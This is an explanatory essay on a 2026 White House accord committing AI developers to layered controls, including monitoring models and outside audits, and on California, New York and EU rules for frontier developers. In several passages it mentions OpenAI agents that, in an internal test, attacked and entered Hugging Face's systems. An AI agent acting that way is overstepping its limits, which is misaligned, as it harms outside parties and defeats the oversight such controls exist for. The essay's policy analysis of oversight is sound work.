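On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

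The one-page accord commits the signatories to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and release, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

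The fourth layer would be new for most of the signatories, judging by their frameworks' scores. It would let directors communicate directly with the auditors, so that executives could not decide alone which findings the board sees. The passage on the committee, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does not give it the power to stop a release. A committee could ensure that the company fixes a fault but have no say in whether the model stays in use in the meantime.

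The accord also lets each company choose its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards. Until they agree, two companies could both report clean audits after tests of very different difficulty.

Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

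The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. That could help if they influence the standards, but it could also leave the committees with little more than plans to review at their first meetings. A committee could make better use of its first meeting by asking the auditor which systems it has not been allowed to test.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord has a practical advantage over one company's promise because the main American developers accepted the same duties on the same day, which partly answers Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. It also allows that governments may later turn its terms into law, and a company that has already appointed a committee and an auditor would have less reason to oppose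 such a law.

The accord is not legally enforceable, however. A signatory that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor faces no penalty under it, whereas a poor INPO inspection can raise a nuclear company's insurance premiums. A company that falsely claimed compliance might face legal action for misleading investors or customers, but it could avoid that risk by saying very little about its compliance.

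Two months before the accord, Branch (2026) made the broader case against voluntary rules in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Developers largely decide for themselves how to test models, how much risk is acceptable for a release and what to disclose. Branch argued that the companies with the strongest commercial reasons to hurry should not make those decisions for everyone else, and he called for legally enforceable standards. The accord's outside auditors address part of this objection, but the companies hire them and the public has no right to see their reports.

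### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than OpenAI was spending every two days to review its agents' past behaviour.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises may encourage it to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian law and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical threshold and makes outside testing optional. It also largely covers released models, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were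 in an internal test. OpenAI still has the stricter Preparedness Framework, but breaking it may not lead to a fine. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation under the Californian law.

SB 53 imposes few requirements on boards. A developer has to describe its internal governance, but doesn't have to create a board committee or get directors' approval for a release. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who is the subject of a report does not receive it. Boeing's board had no such channel for safety complaints before the 737 MAX crashes.

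New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York does not require a board committee for AI safety. The reporting deadline may still lead companies to inform their boards quickly, because they have good reason to tell directors about an incident before notifying the state.

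The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring board oversight. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, and the code gives a board's risk or audit committee as an example of who could be responsible.

None of these laws sets a time limit for telling directors about a dangerous agent. Under California's quarterly rule, a report that an OpenAI employee filed on 27 June 2026 could have reached the board as late as September, more than two months after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.
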